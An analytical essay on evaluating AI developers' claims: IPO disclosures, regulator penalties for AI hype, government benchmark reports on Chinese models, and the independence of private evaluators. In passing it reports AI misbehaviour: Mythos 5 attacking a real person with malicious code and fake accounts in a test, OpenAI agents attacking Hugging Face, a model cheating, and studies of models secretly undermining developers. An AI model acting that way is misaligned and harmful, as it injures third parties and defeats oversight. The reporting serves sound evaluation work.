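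The *Los Angeles Times* columnist, no admirer of Anthropic, found its effort to warn investors remarkable. Boston 25 News counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing (about 28%), compared with 38 of more than 250 pages (at most 15%) for SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer.

The length of the risk factors section is weak evidence of candor, because lawyers list almost anything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The SEC has tried to discourage this by requiring a short summary when the section runs past 15 pages. But an extra warning does a company little harm, while leaving one out could lose it a lawsuit.

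Suppose an AI developer that privately considered catastrophe a serious possibility had a 99% chance of mentioning the risk in its prospectus, and one that considered it remote had a 90% chance. A seriously worried developer would then be only 1.1 times as likely to mention it, so an observer who had seen a 30% chance that the developer was seriously worried should raise that only to 32% after reading the warning. The legalistic tone that bothers Mowshowitz is weak evidence too, since lawyers would probably have insisted on it whatever the founders believed.

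Specific statements about the business deserve more attention. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mowshowitz also reports that the company's core plan is "closing the loop," or using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. CBS News quotes the company's warning that flaws passed from one model to the next this way could be "difficult to detect or remediate." Investors learned from these statements that the company can't easily avoid the danger by changing its plans.

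The prospectus may also be a better guide than speeches to what Anthropic has committed to do. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Amodei argued that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic promised in the prospectus to host embedded evaluators but said that any further slowing had to be industry-wide.

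On the day of the listing, Amodei sounded firmer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident the systems are safe. The two statements are compatible if he meant delaying a particular model that failed its tests. But Anthropic decides how long is necessary, so it would be hard to show it had broken the promise.

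### Penalties for false AI claims

US regulators have punished companies for exaggerating their AI. The SEC protects investors, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising by both listed and unlisted companies. The FTC expects a company to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it, and doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

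| Company and regulator | Claim | What the regulator alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such ability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, listed restaurant-technology firm (SEC, 2025) | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Order to stop, no penalty |
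| Nate, shopping app (SEC, 2025) | AI completed customers' purchases | Contract workers completed them | Fraud charges against the founder, who had raised over $42 million |
| DoNotPay, legal service (FTC, 2024) | It offered a "robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the product matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition firm (FTC, 2024) | Its software had no racial or gender bias | It lacked the evidence | Ban on unsupported claims |
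| Workado, seller of a detector of AI-written text (FTC, 2025) | The detector was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | Ban on unsupported claims |

None of these cases concerned a frontier developer's benchmark scores or safety results. Most were easier to prove, because the product barely used AI or people were doing its work. The closest is the Workado case, in which the company, according to the FTC, had trained its detector for academic writing but sold it for checking text of all kinds. A regulator could make a similar argument against a developer that advertised a score from a harness its customers couldn't use, although a clear footnote would help its defense.

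The penalties were also tiny for a frontier developer. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $225,000 in revenue about every two minutes. Regulators could demand far more from a company of its size, and a shareholder lawsuit could cost even more.

Some developers' parent companies were listed long before Anthropic, with no obvious effect on the reliability of their benchmark scores. Meta had been listed for over a decade when it published the Llama 4 results that its former chief scientist later described as "fudged." One benchmark score may not be material to Meta's investors, since the company makes most of its money from advertising. It is more likely to matter to Anthropic's investors, because Anthropic has little business besides its models.

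Epoch's reruns of the GPQA science test allow a rough comparison between listed and unlisted developers. The scores published by the three listed companies, Meta, Google and Alibaba, averaged 1.6 points higher than Epoch's. For the five developers that were unlisted at the time, the average gap was 0.1 points. With so few models, the difference could easily be due to chance, but these results don't suggest that listed companies report their scores more accurately.

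## What can government evaluations correct, and what can they not?

A government can test an AI model without hoping to sell it, and can write test questions that no developer has seen. Britain and the United States have institutes that do this, and the European Union can now force developers to cooperate. But governments have interests of their own, and the American institute has largely stopped publishing its results.

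### The testers and their powers

AISI, a directorate of Britain's science ministry, has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. It has no power to demand access to a model. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains that it gets access through voluntary agreements with the major developers. AISI publishes results for named American models, as it did for Mythos Preview. Other findings reach the public through system cards, whose text the developer controls.

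The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work carries the name CAISI.

CAISI is small. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the budget at $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan, and says AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply that Britain's AISI has a budget of $80 to $90 million. Transformer also points out that neither the AI companies nor the rest of the federal government has any legal duty to listen to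 CAISI.

Its agreements with developers are voluntary too, and even their existence can be hard to confirm. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would provide new models for testing before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported a week later that the details were no longer on the department's site.

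In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a separate, voluntary process for testing models' hacking abilities before release. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that the benchmarks will be classified, that the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models meet the threshold, and that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Secrecy keeps attackers from finding out which methods the government can detect, but it also means that customers and investors learn nothing from the results. The White House finalized the framework in August but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

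Only the European Commission can compel a developer to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models. If the documents don't show whether a company is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2026, the maximum would be about $1 billion.

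These powers matter most for evidence that developers would rather keep private, such as unfavorable internal tests. They may do less to inform the public, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets. It could learn that a claim was exaggerated and correct the problem without customers ever seeing the evidence.

### DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's

CAISI's most detailed check of a developer's claims concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights. Anyone can download and run such a model, so CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission. It ran the model on rented servers in April 2026, using DeepSeek's recommended settings.

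CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five areas. Two of them are private. One is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation shows only to a few outside parties. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a working program in a different programming language.

| Area | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
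|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimate) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (private) | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
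| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score for V4 on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The match supports DeepSeek's figure and makes a bad set-up an unlikely explanation for V4's low scores on other tests.

The disagreement is about which tests to look at. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 seemed about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's results are similar for science and mathematics, where V4 averages 91% on the five tests and Opus 4.6 89%. But on three tests that DeepSeek didn't report (the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), V4 averages 41% and Opus 4.6 56%.

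This looks like the selective reporting that Turner and colleagues found in drug trials, but the evidence is weaker. DeepSeek couldn't have reported a PortBench score, because CAISI keeps the test private. CAISI's report also doesn't show that DeepSeek ran the other two tests and hid the results.

The gap also exists partly because the science and mathematics tests have become too easy to separate good models from middling ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, averages 87% on them, within two points of Opus 4.6. A developer that reports mostly such tests will appear to have caught up with the leaders even if it hasn't.

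### Where "about 8 months" comes from

To turn the scores into a lag, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ and every task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Because each task has its own difficulty, the method can compare two models that didn't take exactly the same tests, provided enough other models' results connect those tests.

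CAISI fitted the formula to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving each of the five areas equal weight. It then scaled the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. The scores were 800 for V4, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1260 for GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

Finally, CAISI plotted the models against their release dates. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also drew separate trend lines through the record-setting American and Chinese models, and the American line was also about eight months ahead.

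CAISI gives V4's score a margin of error of 28 points. American models gained about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 a month, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. But the margin covers chance variation in the results and doesn't account for the choice of tests, which matters far more. DeepSeek's tests implied that V4 was two months behind, while CAISI's implied eight.

Equal weighting makes hacking a fifth of the total, even though the hacking score rested on a single benchmark. CAISI ran V4 on only a sample of that benchmark's tasks and estimated the rest. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. V4 is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking, so someone who wants help with mathematics would be wrong to assume that it is eight months behind in that subject.

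### GLM-5.2

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a developer's claims with CAISI's own results. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, an open model, on 16 June. Z.ai called it the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that this was probably true. Z.ai also placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar amounts of text.

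CAISI's tests don't support the second claim. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a gap of more than three standard errors. GLM-5.2 also trailed by 12 points on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Z.ai could object that CAISI didn't match the amount of text each model produced, but CAISI also found GLM-5.2 well behind the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The report is probably most useful on hacking, resistance to hijacking (hidden instructions that turn an agent against its user) and safeguards, because Z.ai published no benchmark results for them. CAISI tested all three and got mixed results. No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than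 American models did.

CAISI seems to have given the model a fair chance. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written, and without that prompt the scores were 5 to 10% lower. A less careful tester could have published the lower scores as a correction to Z.ai's scores.

### Other estimates of the lag

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Other testers have measured the same kind of gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Epoch AI made a broader comparison using its index of many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* adds a later result for hacking. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026)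 used Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

| Source | Models and abilities compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's data, as CAISI reads them | V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, overall | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
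| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |

All of these estimates put open models behind. The one based on DeepSeek's own choice of tests shows the smallest gap, and CAISI's figure for V4 shows the largest. For most purposes, the true gap is probably somewhere in between, but the estimates differ partly because the testers measured different things.

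One difference is whether the tests are secret. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months gives CAISI's eight, though the match may be partly luck. According to the same essay, private tests can overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can lower the scores. Epoch found this with GLM-4.6. CAISI avoided the problem by running the models itself.

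The definition of a lag matters almost as much. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). Kimi was eight months behind if we count from GPT-5 and five if we count from Gemini. Epoch's summary has a similar discrepancy. It reports an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement.

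These estimates also go out of date. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reported in October that Moonshot's newest model had passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index seven weeks after Astra's launch. Astra already trailed an Anthropic model on that index, so the full lag is longer than seven weeks. A private test such as PortBench might also show a larger lag.

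### Objections to the DeepSeek report

Readers can't inspect PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI about it just as they have to trust a developer about an internal test. Keeping its questions private does mean that V4 can't have seen the answers in training. But the report's case doesn't depend on PortBench. V4 was 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an outside foundation, and 14 points behind on the hacking test, which is public.

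CAISI could have picked tests on which American models do well. It says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which would have prevented it from dropping tests after seeing V4's results, but that doesn't make the original choice neutral. An American security agency naturally cares about hacking, which is one of V4's weakest areas.

CAISI's limits on computing are harder to defend. It capped how much text each model could read and write on software and hacking tasks, so a model that works slowly but well may reach the cap before it finishes. Every model faced the same cap, which makes the comparison fair for a customer with a fixed budget, but it may underestimate what V4 could do for an attacker who is willing to wait. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of these caps.

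The US government also has an interest in what its evaluations find. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. When CAISI released its first report on DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates", and he called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* carries his statement above the findings.

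A minister who wants to promote American products has the same kind of interest in these results as a company has in its benchmark scores. The best evidence in CAISI's favor is that it has reported inconvenient results. In 2026 it found that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, by 53% on one of them. It also reported that GLM-5.2 had withstood every public hijacking attack. An office that only wanted to promote American AI would probably have left these results out.

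AISI also provides a partial check, since Britain has less to gain from an American lead over China. Its range of four to seven months for hacking includes CAISI's four-month estimate for GLM-5.2. AISI measured only hacking, so nobody has checked the eight-month figure for V4 in the same way.

### American models in CAISI's reports

CAISI doesn't seem to publish comparable reports on American models. Its recent reports are about models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, and American models appear in them only for comparison, sometimes unnamed. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2%, while leading American models, which the institutes didn't identify, averaged 76.2%.

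CAISI has worked differently in the past. In late 2024, under its original name, it published joint reports with AISI on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Access explains some of the difference. CAISI can download an open Chinese model and publish its findings freely. To test a closed American model before release, it needs the developer's cooperation, which it might lose by publishing a harsh report. But AISI depends on the same cooperation and still publishes. CAISI could also buy access to American models after their release, like any customer.

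The comparisons do contain useful evidence about American developers. For its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, though a reader would have to find the results in the appendix. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% of the available points on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, at 70.5% to 65.6%. Anthropic had run Mythos Preview itself for the ExploitBench results that first suggested the model had a large lead in building attacks. CAISI's figures are outside evidence for that lead, and they help explain why people who looked at puzzles thought the two models were equal.

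CAISI may have stopped publishing even these evaluations. In June, White House officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times. Internal testing continued. CAISI still published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November AP described the center as no longer publishing its research.

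CAISSI has since published work on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, requests comments on draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps its user. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that the center developed with Scale AI, a company in which Meta owns a large stake. Guidance and new tests could improve other people's evaluations, but they don't show a customer whether a particular claim about a model is true.

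AP also reported, citing two former officials, that the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money. Either way, an outsider can't treat the center's silence about an American model as a good sign, because CAISI may have found nothing or may have found something it isn't free to publish.

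### What the tests leave out

AISI's dependence on developers could also make it less critical of them. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and any company it embarrasses could refuse to share its next model. Its record so far shows little sign of this. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project, then created fake accounts to pressure someone into approving it.

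AISI then studied why this had happened by giving Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and letting it continue. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked as often as before. When AISI asked, the model answered that the attack would be harmful, then carried it out. Few companies would volunteer such a study of their own product shortly before selling shares. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately, but outsiders can't check that claim.

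That incident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk hacking tests, and it could resume most of its evaluations only around 1 October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical, although AISI had already contributed some tests to the system card.

Evaluators have little time even when nothing goes wrong. The results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared about eight days after the model's release. They are rightly called preliminary, because a few days of testing can show that a model has a capability but is rarely enough to rule one out.

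AISI's latest results show what a government test can add and what its limits are. In December, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with a security firm and protected much better than its earlier ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the models a goal but no plan of attack, and they worked out new techniques during the runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

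AISI's results are the best outside support so far for OpenAI's Critical rating, which a model can receive for attacking a well-defended target in a new way. They don't fully confirm the rating, because no people were defending the network and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for passwords. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI tested both models without their safeguards, so the results don't show whether those safeguards would stop a customer from using the models for the same attacks.

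These tests don't cover most of what developers claim. Both institutes focus on dangerous abilities, especially hacking, and CAISI's broader reports also cover mathematics, science and programming. Neither has measured how many hours Claude saves an Anthropic engineer or how often Astra invents a fact in ordinary office work. A government could investigate such claims if it had access to company records. The Commission can now demand these records to check compliance with the AI Act, but AISI and CAISI can still only request them.

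## How independent are the private evaluators?

Private organizations do most of the outside checking that government institutes don't do. They include METR, Epoch AI, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive or undermine their developers. Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, has agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models. None of the four makes a frontier model, but a developer can still influence what they see and publish.

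### Five kinds of dependence

An evaluator may depend on the company it assesses for:

- money, such as fees, grants or free computing;
- access to unreleased models, internal records and staff;
- permission to publish, if the contract lets the company approve or redact the report;
- future business, meaning the next contract or the next invitation;
- personal ties, such as friends, former colleagues or shares at the company.

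An evaluator can be independent of a developer in one way but not in another. One that takes no fees may still lose access to the developer's models after a harsh report, and one with excellent access may have to keep its findings secret.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and three tests that government AI institutes ran jointly. Evaluators who designed a test but relied on others for computing power, data or models never achieved more than partial independence. In a 2025 test of AI agents, for example, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but there is no record of it running a model. The paper counts control of those resources as part of independence, so its result follows partly from its definition. The result is still a useful warning that an evaluator can contribute a lot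 to a test without controlling it.

### Who pays

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark shows how a financial tie can mislead people even when the published scores are accurate. Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, later explained that a contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time o3 launched. He admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to disclose it, especially to the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

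OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on them, and it decided to hold back the solutions to about 50 problems as a check. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But few people who saw OpenAI's 25% score would have known to ask whether it had access to the solutions.

Epoch has since shown some independence from its funder. In April 2025 it published its own score for o3, which was much lower than OpenAI's headline score. The secrecy clause probably damaged Epoch's credibility more than the money did, because readers can allow for a sponsor only if they know about it.

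Faculty has closer financial ties to the company it will evaluate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic and Accenture also announced a wider partnership in December 2025, which includes a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that people who evaluate a developer from the inside shouldn't have other significant business with it.

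Accenture's other business with Anthropic could matter more to it than the evaluation fee. Suppose the evaluation earned Accenture $10 million a year and the other work earned $200 million. A dispute that cost Accenture 5% of the other work would lose it as much as the evaluation brings in. This is a reason to treat Faculty as a hired tester, closer to a company's own consultant than to an independent body, though it doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient with Anthropic.

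METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, and Anthropic has discussed pilot projects with other nonprofits that would use their own funds. An unpaid evaluator can still depend financially on the developer, since it may need free computing or model use that the developer can withdraw. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organization from helping to evaluate it, but this rule doesn't cover Apollo's own earnings.

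### Access and the next invitation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They deserve credit for persisting, but they could ask only for records they had noticed were missing.

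METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information. They also said that some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions reflected a worry that they might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

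This admission is believable because it makes both organizations look less independent. It also shows that the prospect of future business can influence an evaluator that isn't selling anything. Softening one report might serve the public if it led to five more investigations, but someone who reads only the first report can't tell how much the evaluator softened it.

METR has also acknowledged that when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it took many of the company's answers on trust, and that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for privileged access.

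### Who decides what gets published

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with almost as much access as an employee. He wanted them to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and the company said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

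On 5 October, however, both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and preventing anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

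Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

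Redaction can have much the same effect as a veto if the developer decides what is confidential. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The facts that a company most wants to keep from competitors, such as how it trained a model, may also show whether the model is safe.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what was redacted.

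Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who are collaborating with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer people at METR can check the team's reasoning as a result.

METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterward. A trial period is reasonable for an organization that will handle dangerous information, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic in a review that it can't publish without Anthropic's approval.

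In the first big test of its terms, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic had publicly understated its acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The terms protected METR's right to disagree but didn't give readers enough evidence to decide who was right.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and separately examine its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

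Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can talk only to employees whom OpenAI selects, though it may suggest candidates. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavorable.

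Apollo can publish its own conclusions in two reports. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally vouches for it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to vouch for something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. So if an employee told Apollo about a problem that left no written trace, the public might never learn what the problem was.

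Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. His objection seems right, because the assessors may question only staff on an approved list, and few employees face that restriction. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still meet the pledge later.

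### How the four evaluators compare

| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No payment for its test of Opus 5.5 | Staff with a financial interest can't take part | OpenAI funded FrontierMath | Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Access | Essential for its work inside developers | Essential, and limited to agreed questions | Not needed for tests of models on sale | Essential |
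| Permission to publish | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can redact evidence and must vouch for some of it | Usually not needed, but a contract once hid its funder | Anthropic may approve new evaluators' reports |
| Future business | Further invitations | Further assessments | Further funding for benchmarks | Further evaluations and Accenture's other work |

Epoch depends least on developers when it tests a public model, but it then sees the least of what happens inside the company. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should routinely inspect how developers train their models, and says it intends to offer such inspections. It may be right that they are needed, but it would benefit if developers or lawmakers agreed.

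The four assessors that OpenAI chose also differ in how much future business they could expect. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though it knows it could receive another such offer.

### Friends and former colleagues

Personal ties are common because so few people know how to do this work. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 to co-found a company that builds training environments for AI agents. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) quotes a Center for Democracy & Technology assessment that many evaluators have "much cultural or social entanglement" with developers' staff. People who share friends and a view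 of AI risk may also miss the same things.

It is less clear which way these ties might bias the findings. An evaluator might go easy on a friend's work. But many people at METR and Apollo took their jobs because they think AI could be very dangerous, and their work matters more if that is true, which could lead them to overstate the danger.

A critic can make a serious case that METR isn't a real check on Anthropic or OpenAI. It evaluates their models at their invitation, sees what they let it see, and omits from its reports what they redact. It can't delay a launch or fine anyone. A developer can also gain credibility from METR's name on a narrow evaluation, as Anthropic did in its launch post for Opus 5.5.

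However, METR keeps publishing findings that developers wouldn't have chosen. It has contradicted Anthropic's account of its own progress, called a company survey weak evidence, and reported how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. When Anthropic planned to revise its February risk report, METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix describing how the two differed. Apollo has also secured the right to tell readers what it couldn't assess at OpenAI, which suggests that it doesn't exist only to flatter the companies it evaluates.

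METR can't force a developer to do anything, as the critic says, but its favorable findings still carry some weight because it also publishes unfavorable ones. They carry the most weight on questions where METR could test a model itself, and the least where it had to accept the developer's records as complete.

### What happened when auditors changed paymasters

Economists have tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. These plants already had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

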